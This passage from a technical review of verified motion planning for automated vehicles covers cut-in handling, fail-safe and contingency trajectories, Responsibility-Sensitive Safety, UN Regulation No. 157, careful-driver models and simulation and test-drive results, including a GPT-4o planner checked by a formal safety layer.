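If the fallback ends with the ego vehicle following another at a safe distance, a closer cut-in also makes that end state unsafe. If it ends at a standstill, the ego vehicle, once stopped, can at least avoid driving into the vehicle that cut in. Once the assumption has failed, the ego vehicle has no verified fallback, and the induction can't restart until the vehicle verifies a new one. In the example, gentle braking restores the safe distance about three seconds after the cut-in, including the reaction delay.

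A newly revealed object causes a similar failure if the prediction covered only visible vehicles. In the cut-out example, the stored fallback needs more road than there is between the ego vehicle and the stopped car. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view, but here even immediate detection is too late. If the prediction had included a phantom vehicle, the ego vehicle would have driven further back or more slowly, and its fallback would have remained valid.

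Orzechowski and colleagues simulated this difference at a T-junction where a container hid one arm of the main road until the ego vehicle was about two metres from merging. Without phantom vehicles, the ego vehicle kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, saw an approaching car and braked fully, but too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. With phantom vehicles, it slowed early and stopped to give way. If the road had been empty, it would have slowed to about 2.4 m/s before it could see far enough to continue.

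### Replacing an outdated fallback

When a driver breaks the assumptions, many planners still carry out the stored fallback. Benciolini, Fink and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Handling Unanticipated Behaviors*, object that this fallback was computed for traffic that no longer exists. Their planner computes a new response every 0.1 seconds:

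1. It plans an efficient trajectory that accepts a small probability of collision at each step.
2. It checks whether, after the first 0.1 seconds of that trajectory, the ego vehicle could still avoid every motion within the assumed limits. If so, it carries out that first part.
3. If not, it looks for a trajectory from the current position that avoids all those motions.
4. If none exists, it chooses the trajectory with the lowest estimated probability of collision.

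Step 2 saves time by establishing that a safe trajectory exists without computing one. In a simulated overtaking scene on a German motorway, the planner took 3.9 milliseconds per cycle, compared with 12.3 for an earlier planner that computed and stored a fallback each time.

In a scene recorded on US Highway 101, traffic around the ego vehicle braked harder than the model allowed. After two seconds, the ego vehicle had no trajectory that avoided every motion assumed for the surrounding traffic. With the earlier planner, it carried out the stored fallback and braked in the middle of its lane. With the new planner, it braked and steered left, as several drivers in the recording had done.

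This shows that the new planner responds to current traffic, but not that it prevents more crashes. Benciolini and colleagues chose two scenes, ended the second simulation 0.4 seconds after the planners diverged, and reported no difference in collisions. The probabilities in step 4 also come from the model of driver behaviour that has just proved wrong.

Minimising the probability of a collision may not minimise harm. Benciolini and colleagues compare two options, one with a 40 percent chance of a collision of 10 percent severity and the other with a 30 percent chance of a collision of 20 percent severity. The expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, is 4 percent for the first option and 6 percent for the second, but step 4 would select the second because a collision is less likely. They suggest including severity in the calculation and regard the balance between probability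 and severity as both an ethical and a technical question.

Some systems use an unverified action as a last resort. Spieker and colleagues let a vehicle try alternative manoeuvres, or continue its last command, before it makes an emergency stop, which does not have to be verified. *Mosaic* (2026) also makes an unverified emergency stop if neither its learned planner nor its rule-based planner produces an acceptable trajectory. The stop ensures that the vehicle always has a command to carry out, but it may not be safe with another car close behind.

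A fallback must also start from wherever the last accepted plan has left the vehicle. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a learned planner with a fallback layer that controlled the vehicle for about 7.9 percent of driving time in road tests in San Francisco. In one failure, the learned planner had brought the vehicle close to the lane boundary when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance.

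### One trajectory or a strategy

A fail-safe trajectory has to avoid every permitted motion of the other vehicles, even though each vehicle will make only one. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) argues that this requirement rules out much safe driving. Suppose a slow car in the right lane might stay there or move left. Within a few seconds, its predicted region covers both lanes, so no single trajectory gets past. But the car cannot block both lanes at once, so the ego vehicle can pass on the left if the car stays and on the right if the car moves.

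Da therefore plans a strategy, which assigns a trajectory to each possible future. It must meet two requirements:

- Each trajectory must avoid collisions in its own future.
- If two futures are identical up to time t − δ, where δ is the sensing delay, their trajectories must be identical up to time t. Without this rule, the ego vehicle would have to react to a lane change before it could see it.

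One of the futures will turn out to be the real one. At any moment, the ego vehicle follows the trajectory for some future that matches what it has seen so far. By the second requirement, this trajectory has been the same up to now as the trajectory for the real future. The first requirement makes the trajectory for the real future free of collisions, so the ego vehicle does not collide.

Da compared the two approaches in 100 variations of the overtaking scene, with the other car driving at 1 m/s and the ego vehicle's target speed set to 10 m/s. The planner limited to one trajectory for all futures never overtook and averaged 5.02 m/s, while the strategy planner overtook every time without a collision and averaged 9.94 m/s. In a harder test, the ego vehicle had to merge into a row of closely spaced cars. The strategy planner reduced collisions from 16 to 5 percent, and Da attributes the remaining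 collisions to scripted cars that sometimes moved unrealistically or maliciously.

The overtaking test excluded lane changes that began just as the ego vehicle was about to pass, which Da also classes as malicious. The strategy was therefore not tested against the most dangerous moves, a limitation it shares with predictions that leave out prohibited cut-ins. The strategy also depends on the ego vehicle continuing to see and respond in time. Da assumed a sensing delay of 0.1 seconds, and at a closing speed of 9 m/s each additional 0.1 seconds closes the gap by another 0.9 metres. If the sensors fail completely, the ego vehicle can no longer determine which possible future is occurring, and Da accepts that it then needs a single trajectory that avoids a collision in all of them.

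### Keeping several branches open

Contingency planners apply this idea to a small number of futures. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes reactive planners, which switch to a fallback after they detect a cut-in, from proactive ones, which plan for several outcomes in advance. *CoPlanner* (2025) defines a proactive plan as one in which the ego vehicle drives the same short opening segment in every plausible future and then branches. The planner chooses an opening that keeps every branch possible, which may mean slowing slightly before any vehicle has cut in.

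The shared first step also lets the vehicle respond to a fault that is detected late. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives the main plan and the fallback the same first control input. If a monitor detects a perception fault one step later, the vehicle has already completed the first step of its fallback and can carry out the rest. This works only if the monitor does not miss the fault.

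*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that computes two four-second branches, which share their first 0.4 seconds. The main branch avoids the positions that other vehicles would reach at constant velocity. The contingency branch avoids a larger region, based on how each driver has behaved so far. For each vehicle, the software keeps an ellipse that contains all the accelerations observed so far, and enlarges the ellipse whenever a new one falls outside. The planner optimises both branches together, and a weight determines how much the contingency branch affects the result.

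They tested this on a recorded highway scene in which a car paused partway through a move across several lanes, then abruptly continued as the ego vehicle approached. They ran the scene three times at each of 11 starting gaps. The table also shows jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt.

| Planner | Collisions in 33 runs | Mean speed | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
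| Yang and colleagues' planner | 0 | 19.3 m/s | 3.1 m/s³ |
| Same, with constant-velocity predictions in both branches | 9 | 19.9 m/s | 3.2 m/s³ |
| Same, with worst-case regions in the contingency branch | 0 | 15.8 m/s | 7.1 m/s³ |
| Earlier planner with constant-velocity predictions | 6 | 20.2 m/s | 3.8 m/s³ |
| Earlier planner with learned regions and one trajectory | 0 | 14.3 m/s | 10.2 m/s³ |

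The last planner learned its regions the same way but had to avoid them with a single trajectory, and it drove 5 m/s slower. This supports the case for branching. The evidence on safety is weaker, because all 33 runs replayed one cut-in. Even if the runs had been independent, the absence of collisions would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to 9 percent.

The formal guarantee is weakest during a cut-in. It holds only while each driver's accelerations stay inside the learned ellipse, and for continuous driving the time between updates must also exceed the four-second horizon. In the tests, the ellipse initially allowed sideways accelerations of only 0.1 m/s², a deliberate underestimate. A smooth five-second lane change reaches almost 0.9 m/s², so if a driver has been steady until then, the lane change forces an update and suspends the guarantee. Yang and colleagues rely on the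 planner to adapt quickly enough, as it did in these runs and in two overtaking tests with 1:10-scale vehicles.

The length of the shared opening determines how long the ego vehicle keeps both options. In a simulated intersection, a short opening led to more assertive driving. With an opening of 1.6 seconds or more, the ego vehicle slowed down until the other driver's intention was clear.

The number of possible futures multiplies with each additional vehicle. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) simulated a highway overtaking manoeuvre around four vehicles with two possible intentions each, which gives 16 combinations. A planner with one branching time failed to complete the manoeuvre within the simulation. A planner with four branching times, which could wait for each driver's intention to become clear, overtook safely. However, its median computing time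 was 2.14 seconds per plan, during which the ego vehicle would travel 43 metres at 20 m/s.

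## Who must prevent the collision when another vehicle cuts in?

A driver who cuts in chooses the new gap, so the ego vehicle can lose its safe distance through no action of its own. A workable safety condition must therefore state what each driver has to do after the gap shrinks.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known condition of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses as formulas the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Two of its informal rules apply directly to cut-ins: nobody may cut in recklessly, and anyone who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so.

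RSS treats distance along the road and distance across it separately. Along the road, the formula resembles the earlier one for the safe distance, except that the rear car may accelerate at up to a during its reaction delay ρ. If the rear car travels at v_r and then brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car travels at v_f and brakes at no more than b_f, the required gap is

d = v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

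or zero if this comes out negative.

For the sideways distance, suppose both cars accelerate towards each other at the model's maximum sideways rate during the delay, then brake sideways at a minimum rate until their sideways motion stops. The distance is safe if they end up at least a small margin apart, to allow for wandering within the lane. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 10 centimetres, two cars driving straight need 16 centimetres between them. If one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.41 metres.

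A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short at once, so cars may drive side by side in neighbouring lanes. What the drivers must do depends on which distance was still safe just before the danger began:

- If it was the distance along the road, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder once its reaction delay has passed, until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_f.
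- If it was the sideways distance, each car must stop moving towards the other.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that if everyone on a multi-lane road responds in this way, no collision occurs. Two cars cannot collide without first entering a dangerous situation, and at that point they still have room for the required response. The ego vehicle can also work out its required response to each car separately and obey the strictest limit. This method would fail if, for instance, RSS required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because a driver might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time. *Slow Down, Move Over* gives a machine-checked proof of the rule for distance along the road, but a cut-in also depends on the sideways rule.

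### A cut-in at 20 metres

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s and a car in the next lane at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle has a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The other car can brake at 8 m/s². The required gap is

12.5 + 0.25 + 56.3 − 25 = 44.1 metres

The other car now enters the ego lane only 20 metres ahead. If the other car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle has plenty of room. Even if the ego vehicle accelerates throughout its delay, the gap shrinks by 2.75 metres in that time and by another 3 metres while the ego vehicle brakes to the other car's speed. This leaves about 14 metres between them.

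If the other car instead brakes fully as soon as it has entered the lane, it stops 45 metres from where the ego vehicle was at that moment. The ego vehicle needs 69.1 metres to stop, so it hits the other car after 1.9 seconds, at a closing speed of 12.8 m/s (46 km/h). A faster planner would not prevent this collision, because even with no delay the ego vehicle would need 52.1 metres.

Under RSS, the driver who cut in had to prevent the collision. The gap along the road was below 44.1 metres before the lane change, but this was not dangerous while the cars were in different lanes. The danger began when the sideways distance became too short, so the entering driver had to stop moving across. The ego vehicle was driving straight and had already met its basic duty. If the other car had entered 50 metres ahead, the gap would have fallen below 44.1 metres about 1.2 seconds later, and the ego vehicle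 would then have had to brake.

The basic duty alone would let the ego vehicle drive into a car that cut in and held its speed. RSS therefore adds a second duty when the other driver fails to respond properly. The ego vehicle must then carry out a manoeuvre that avoids the collision, ends the dangerous situation and respects its duties towards everyone else, if one exists. The search for this manoeuvre assumes that the other car will keep its present acceleration, so it uses a single predicted future instead of the worst case. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies RSS to common crash types from US accident data, calls the manoeuvre a "minimal evasive effort", in which the ego vehicle is expected to brake moderately. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* adds that the vehicle must cross a lane line if it needs to do so to avoid a crash safely.

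In the example, the ego vehicle must therefore brake if the other car keeps its speed. If the other car brakes fully and there is no room to steer around it, no manoeuvre can avoid a collision. The second duty then no longer applies, and its definition does not require the ego vehicle even to reduce the impact speed, although any sensible designer would make it brake anyway.

### Time to restore the gap

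Pek and colleagues point out that no regulation specifies when or how a following driver must react to a vehicle that merges ahead. In their formalised version of the rules, the ego vehicle must restore the safe distance within a time Δt of detecting the cut-in. The designer sets Δt, and a larger value permits gentler braking. They used two seconds in their simulations.

In the example, the time needed to restore the RSS distance depends on how hard the ego vehicle brakes. Suppose the other car stays at 20 m/s and the ego vehicle holds its speed during its delay. If the ego vehicle then brakes at 6 m/s², the gap is safe again 1.6 seconds after the cut-in. To meet a two-second limit, it has to brake at about 4.5 m/s². At a more comfortable 2 m/s², it needs 4.2 seconds and has no guarantee during that time. Harder braking, however, leaves the driver behind less time to react.

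This kind of allowance is unavoidable because people often change lanes into short gaps. Pek and colleagues checked 556 recorded lane changes on US Highway 101 against their rules. With a human reaction delay of one second, only about 40 percent counted as safe. The test is strict because it assumes that the driver behind in the new lane may accelerate fully until the lane change is complete, and some lane changes failed only because of this assumption. Even so, an automated vehicle that treated every lane change that failed the test as an emergency would brake hard very often.

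### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulators have had to define numerically which collisions an automated vehicle must prevent. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a vehicle in its lane without driver input, at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and that separate oncoming traffic. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, a requirement similar to the second duty in RSS.

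If a cut-in shortens the following distance, the vehicle must restore it "at the next available opportunity" and without harsh braking, unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation sets no deadline comparable to Δt. It sets the following distance for speeds up to 60 km/h, which rises to 1.6 seconds of travel for a car at 60 km/h. National rules apply above that speed. The gap in the example is only 0.8 seconds of travel.

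The system must avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, but this requirement does not apply if that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. For the cut-in itself, the system must avoid a collision under three conditions. The entering car must keep a constant speed, lower than the ego vehicle's. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. And at that point the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed v_rel, must exceed

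v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Multiplying by v_rel gives a distance, v_rel²/12 + 0.35·v_rel, which is how much the gap shrinks if the ego vehicle waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match. The system therefore has at least 1.07 seconds from the first visible movement to full braking.

At the example's closing speed of 5 m/s, the threshold is 0.77 seconds, or 3.8 metres. The cut-in at 20 metres has a time to collision of four seconds, so the ego vehicle must avoid a collision if the other car keeps its speed. At the same speeds, RSS requires 44.1 metres, more than eleven times the UN threshold, because the RSS distance must suffice even if the front car brakes fully, whereas the UN threshold is based on the front car not braking at all. A vehicle could therefore meet the cut-in rule and still have no safety guarantee during the seconds after a cut-in.

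Outside these conditions, the system must still try to minimise the risk to everyone involved, but the regulation does not require it to fully succeed. The system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy because a collision looks hard to avoid.

The regulation is still changing. The United Nations lists amendments up to 19 January 2026. On the website GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157* (2025) describes a supplement that restricts where the system may change lanes, and *UN R157* (2026) reports a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, further supplements are due for a vote in March 2027. None of these summaries mentions a change to the cut-in rule.

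### A careful driver as the yardstick

Deciding whether a collision was preventable requires a standard for what a good driver would have done. UN Regulation No. 157 refers to a competent and careful human driver, and engineers have built several mathematical models of such a driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them: the Fuzzy Safety Model from the regulation, a model from the Japanese car industry, and RSS used as a driver model.

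The Fuzzy Safety Model computes two danger scores between 0 and 1. One rises as the driver loses the ability to stop behind a car that brakes at 7 m/s². The other rises when a collision is imminent even if both cars continue as they are. If only the first score is above zero, the model driver brakes at up to 4 m/s², in proportion to the score. Once the second rises too, braking increases from 4 towards 6 m/s². The model driver starts to brake 0.75 seconds after the danger arises, and the braking then builds up gradually.

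After the cut-in at 20 metres, the score for possible hard braking is at its maximum, as it is for any gap below about 44 metres at these speeds. The score for an imminent collision stays at zero until the gap is under 7 metres. The model driver therefore brakes at 4 m/s² and easily avoids the other car if it keeps its speed. If the other car immediately brakes fully, the model driver also hits it, because stopping takes at least 70.8 metres and only 45 are available. By this standard, the ego vehicle could not have prevented the collision.

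Xiao and colleagues used the models to sort simulated crashes by responsibility. Their system, CARS, controls one car at a time in simulated traffic and learns to provoke collisions with an automated driving system. It picks the car best placed to create a conflict and can switch to another as traffic moves. A neural network trained on recorded traffic generates the chosen car's motion, and reinforcement learning rewards closing in and colliding. The published reward contains no term for responsibility, so Xiao and colleagues assess it afterwards. They replay each collision with the provoking car's motion unchanged, while a model driver controls the ego vehicle's speed along its original path. If the model driver avoids the collision, they attribute the original one to the driving system.

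The table shows the share of collisions that each model driver avoided. Xiao and colleagues trained CARS on the city traffic and applied it to the other two settings without retraining.

| Traffic | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

In the city, CARS produced 408 collisions. All three models of a careful driver avoided 73.8 percent of them, and none avoided 2.2 percent. For the remaining 24 percent, whether the driving system was at fault depends on which model it is compared with. That is a large share for a legal standard to leave unsettled, and a manufacturer would have an interest in which model a regulator chose.

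Separating avoidable from unavoidable collisions matters even more for older test methods. When Xiao and colleagues applied the Fuzzy Safety Model to collisions from STRIVE, an earlier program that generates dangerous scenarios, the model driver avoided only 7.3 percent of them. A planner's collision count in such a test mostly reflects how aggressively the other car drove.

These percentages describe scenarios that a program made dangerous on purpose, so they do not show how often automated vehicles are at fault on the road. The driving systems were learned planners without a safety proof. The model drivers only brake. If one of them avoids a collision, the collision was preventable, at least against a car that would not have reacted to the braking. If it fails, swerving might still have worked, so the true share of preventable collisions could be higher than the table suggests, particularly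 at roundabouts, where braking is often not the best response.

### Is freedom from blame enough?

Critics of blame-based conditions object that a passenger is just as badly hurt when the other driver is at fault. The same objection applies to legal safety, which rules out only accidents that the ego vehicle causes. Mobileye expects automated vehicles to be responsible for accidents 1,000 times less often than human drivers, but that figure leaves out the accidents that other people cause.

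Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no vehicle can prevent every collision. On a motorway with several lanes, a car may have others in front, behind and on both sides, and nothing it does can stop them from driving into it. It could rule out such situations only by staying parked. Drivers must make reasonable assumptions about one another, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers used in those assumptions. For instance, if the car ahead were assumed to brake without limit, the RSS formula would give the same following distance behind a moving car as behind a stationary one, and traffic could not flow.

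The example supports their reply. To stay safe even if the car in the next lane cut in 20 metres ahead and immediately braked fully, the ego vehicle would have to slow from 25 to 19.5 m/s before that car began to change lanes. This is slower than the other car, so the ego vehicle could never overtake it.

But this shows only that the ego vehicle cannot prevent some collisions. It does not follow that the vehicle should aim only to avoid blame, which sometimes conflicts with reducing harm. Pek and colleagues describe an ego vehicle at the end of a traffic jam, with a braking car ahead and an accelerating car behind. If the ego vehicle slows to keep its distance from the car ahead and is hit from behind, the driver behind is liable. It might reduce the harm by choosing a speed halfway between theirs, for example 20 m/s if the other cars travel at 10 and 30 m/s. That would soften the impact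 from behind but risk a collision in front, for which the ego vehicle could be liable. Pek and colleagues think it should be free to take that risk, and ask legislators to settle the matter.

German law already requires automated vehicles to do more than avoid being at fault. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) explains that a 2021 amendment requires them to have an accident prevention system designed to avoid and reduce damage. The vehicle then has to judge, while driving, whether it can still avoid a collision. If it gives up too early, it may prepare for an impact it could have escaped, and if it recognises an unavoidable collision too late, it loses time to prepare. Zhao and colleagues want a clear-cut distinction between avoidable and unavoidable collisions, but the disagreement among the model drivers in the CARS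 study suggests that many cases will be hard to classify even afterwards.

Both sides agree that the ego vehicle must try to avoid a collision after a bad cut-in, whoever caused it. They differ more over what it must do beforehand. Under the basic RSS rules, a car 20 metres ahead in the next lane places no limit on the ego vehicle's speed. Regulation No. 157 requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles that might cut in, but does not specify how much. If the ego vehicle in the example had slowed to 22 m/s as a precaution, it would still have hit the braking car, but at a closing speed of 11.0 m/s instead of 12.8 m/s. Whether that reduction is worth the lost time depends on how often drivers cut in this closely and then brake hard. A developer cannot learn this from a record that includes only the collisions its own vehicles caused.

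## How do verified planners perform in simulation, recorded traffic and test drives?

Realised safety is how often collisions actually happen when a vehicle drives, as opposed to what someone has proved about it. Before a vehicle enters public service, researchers can measure it in simulated traffic, in recorded traffic with a simulated ego vehicle added, or with a test car. The failures in such tests have four kinds of cause:

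- Assumption: another road user did something that the plan had ruled out.
- Sensing: the vehicle had a wrong picture of its surroundings.
- Model: the formal model described the vehicle or the traffic badly.
- Implementation: the planner or controller was badly designed, tuned or programmed.

Better predictions of other drivers help only with failures of assumption.

### A checked language model on a simulated highway

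Lin and colleagues tested their system, SANDRA, on a simulated highway. Five times per second, GPT-4o ranked three combinations of a speed action and a lane action, and the ego vehicle carried out the highest-ranked one that passed the check. The other cars followed the intelligent driver model, a formula that computes a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead.

Lin and colleagues ran tests in three settings: four lanes with moderate traffic, four lanes with dense traffic, and five lanes with dense traffic. In each setting, they ran ten random starting scenes three times each, for a total of 30 six-second runs. For comparison, they also tested DiLu, an earlier driving system that is based on a language model and has no formal check. The table gives the results in that order. The distances include only runs without a collision.

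| Planner | Runs without a collision | Distance travelled | Time steps spent on the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3 / 53.3 / 76.7% | 117 / 95 / 102 m | – |
| SANDRA, constant-velocity predictions | 83.3 / 73.3 / 83.3% | 114 / 94 / 99 m | 6.5 / 6.8 / 7.3% |
| Same, with traffic rules | 100 / 96.7 / 100% | 84 / 68 / 73 m | 25.2 / 25.0 / 26.1% |
| SANDRA, set-based predictions | 100 / 100 / 100% | 114 / 89 / 86 m | 3.8 / 7.4 / 7.9% |
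| Same, with traffic rules | 100 / 100 / 100% | 86 / 70 / 72 m | 25.9 / 26.9 / 25.8% |

Checking plans against constant-velocity predictions hardly helped. Across all three settings, SANDRA collided in 18 of 90 runs with these predictions and DiLu in 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In moderate traffic, DiLu did better. Lin and colleagues explain that other cars may have moved very differently from the predictions in critical situations, which would mean the collisions happened because the constant-velocity assumption failed.

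After traffic rules were added to the check, only one of 90 runs ended in a collision, although the predictions still assumed constant velocity. The safe-distance rule is probably the reason, because it requires the ego vehicle to leave enough room to stop if the lead vehicle brakes hard, which restores a worst-case assumption about the lead vehicle. Lin and colleagues note that the fallback can still fail if the ego vehicle already has no safe action left.

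With set-based predictions, the ego vehicle had no collisions, whether or not the check included traffic rules. Compared with constant-velocity predictions, set-based predictions reduced the distance it covered by 1, 5 and 12 percent in the three settings, while adding the rules to constant-velocity predictions reduced it by 26 to 27 percent. However, set-based predictions led to more unnecessary braking. Without traffic rules in the check, the ego vehicle obeyed the rule against braking abruptly without reason in 14 to 16 of the 30 time steps, compared with 20 to 22 for constant-velocity predictions.

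Much of the progress the ego vehicle loses by following the rules is due to where it starts in the simulator. In most scenes it begins closer to the car ahead than the safe distance, so it spends the first few steps on emergency braking and then has to catch up. This initial delay would affect a smaller share of a longer drive.

It also means that the ego vehicle often started closer to the lead vehicle than a proof of safe following allows. If the lead vehicle had braked fully in the first second of such a run, the ego vehicle might have hit it. The simulator has no emergency manoeuvres, so Lin and colleagues used a stronger version of its "slower" command as the fallback, which is simpler than a fail-safe trajectory checked all the way to a safe state. The perfect score is therefore partly due to traffic that gave the ego vehicle time to recover.

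The number of runs is also small. Even if the 30 runs in each setting were independent, the true collision rate could still be nearly 10 percent with no collisions observed. The runs were not independent, because each starting scene appeared three times. If the three repeats of a scene always ended the same way, each setting would have only ten independent results, and the rate could be as high as 26 percent. All 90 runs with set-based predictions and no traffic rules total nine minutes and less than nine kilometres of driving.

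More runs of the same kind would narrow this range but would not test what happens when a driver breaks the assumptions. The set-based predictions allowed other cars to accelerate or brake at up to 12 m/s², and cars that follow the intelligent driver model may never do anything outside those predictions.

### Recorded traffic and test drives

Recorded traffic captures the abrupt braking and close cut-ins of real drivers, but those drivers cannot react to a simulated ego vehicle. On 800 recorded urban scenes, Lin and colleagues found that at least one of GPT-4o's three proposals passed the check in 99.8 percent of cases on average. They used the other cars' recorded movements as the predictions, so the predictions were always right. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o usually proposed something workable, but it does not measure robustness to wrong predictions. Lin and colleagues also left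 traffic rules out of the check because many of the recorded drivers had broken them.

In a scene from Göppingen, Germany, the ego vehicle approached traffic lights at 7.7 m/s with the instruction to "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate and move into the right lane. The set of states that the ego vehicle could reach without a collision shrank until it was empty after 2.4 seconds, because the vehicle ahead took up all the remaining space. This was just within the planning horizon of 2.5 seconds, and a check that looked only 2.3 seconds ahead would have passed the action.

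The second choice, changing lanes at the same speed, also failed. The third, slowing down in the current lane, passed even with set-based predictions. But it failed once Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules, because the ego vehicle was going too fast to restore the safe distance without braking abruptly. The vehicle then used its fail-safe trajectory and stopped.

In their 2020 work on legal safety, Pek and colleagues used critical urban scenes they had recorded in real traffic. The ego vehicle carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users. This is a good test of the safety layer because such a planner keeps proposing dangerous motions that the layer has to replace. Pek and colleagues concluded that online verification could drastically reduce accidents. But they chose the scenes for being critical, so the results can't be used to estimate how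 often accidents would happen in ordinary driving.

In the earlier paper *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated their method on a real automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Like the later set-based methods, it compared the regions that the ego vehicle and other road users might occupy, and it allowed for sensor noise, disturbances and an uncertain starting state.

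Later tests with BMW cars, such as the stop in front of a foam dummy and the 68 kilometres of driving near Munich, were too short to measure a collision rate.

### An overtaking planner that drove until it crashed

*Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Real-time Overtaking Planning* (Pagojus, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes an overtaking planner for a straight rural road with oncoming traffic. The group, at the University of Glasgow, let a simulated vehicle drive until it failed. The planner builds a model of the current traffic and uses the model checker Spin to search for an execution that violates the claim that the ego vehicle never manages to overtake. Any such execution is a way to overtake without a collision, and the ego vehicle carries out its actions in order.

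The model divides the road into 21-metre sections and time into steps of about three seconds. All other cars move forward exactly one section per step, which corresponds to 25.2 km/h. The planner therefore assumes that other cars keep their speed and lane during a manoeuvre. In the simulation they did, so the assumption could not fail. The prediction error came mainly from the coarse grid, and to allow for it, Pagojus and colleagues kept the ego vehicle out of the sections directly in front of and behind an oncoming car.

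The ego vehicle made a new plan only when it detected another vehicle or had finished its current plan. When it planned more often, it would brake hard and abandon a manoeuvre it could have completed if a new measurement put the oncoming car slightly closer than before. Pagojus and colleagues paused the simulation for the three seconds that Spin took to compile each model.

This way of planning would leave little room for error with real drivers. The simulated traffic drives on the left, so overtaking one car directly ahead takes at least four actions (move right, accelerate twice and move left), or about 12 seconds. If an oncoming car travelled at 10 m/s instead of the assumed 7, it would end up 36 metres closer than planned, which is more than the 21-metre length of the forbidden section in front of it. The planner would not make a new plan because of the change in speed alone.

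Pagojus and colleagues ran the simulation 12 times, each time until the vehicle failed. In total, the vehicle covered 525 kilometres and overtook 2,672 cars. Half of the runs lasted more than 40.6 kilometres and 214 overtakes, and Pagojus and colleagues base on these figures their statement that the vehicle drives at least 40 kilometres on average before a collision. The shortest run was 10 kilometres and the longest 102. The vehicle overtook about five cars per kilometre, far more than in normal driving.

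The published distances and times are inconsistent. Driving 525 kilometres in the stated 31 hours and 20 minutes gives an average speed of 17 km/h, which is slower than the cars the vehicle was overtaking. The failure rate is therefore better measured per overtake than per kilometre, and it was one failure in about 223 overtakes.

Errors in sensing caused 11 of the 12 failures:

- In six runs, the ego vehicle detected a gap between two cars where there was none.
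- In three, it detected a car that did not exist and so could not find a gap to return to.
- In two, it placed two cars in the same section of road.

In the remaining run, a steering fault sent the vehicle into a spin. Pagojus and colleagues attribute the sensing errors to how the simulator, the Unity game engine, imitates a laser range finder. A real sensor would make different errors. The planner always found a manoeuvre that was safe given the traffic the vehicle had sensed, so a proof about the plan could not have prevented any of these crashes.

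### Faults in planners and in models of other drivers

Verification tools can also find faults before a vehicle drives. In 2017, O'Kelly and colleagues combined two such tools in a system called AVCAD. One tool, S-TaLiRo, simulates a scenario many times, measures how close each run comes to breaking a requirement, and uses the results to search for a run that does. This search is quick but cannot prove that a design is safe. The other tool, dReach, which was used for the earlier lane-change proof, is exhaustive but slower.

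At the T-junction described earlier, the model of the other driver caused the rear-end collision, and the planner caused the failure to yield. To tell these causes apart, O'Kelly and colleagues had to look at each collision and judge whether a real driver would behave that way.

They then took a cruise controller that had worked on straight highways and tested it on a curved slip road. It kept switching between holding its speed and holding its distance to the car ahead. The target speed went up and down, and the ego vehicle had trouble following its planned path. S-TaLiRo found the problem within eight seconds, while dReach took more than five hours to find it. For longer slip roads, dReach proved in about three minutes that the controller was safe. The problem therefore came from using the controller outside the conditions it was designed for.

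The ego vehicle rear-ended another car on a highway bend with a radius of 100 metres because its distance controller reacted too weakly and it estimated the gap as if the road were straight. O'Kelly and colleagues made the controller react more strongly and increased the desired gap. The 10,000 collision-free simulated runs mentioned earlier came after this correction. None of these faults involved a surprising move by another driver.

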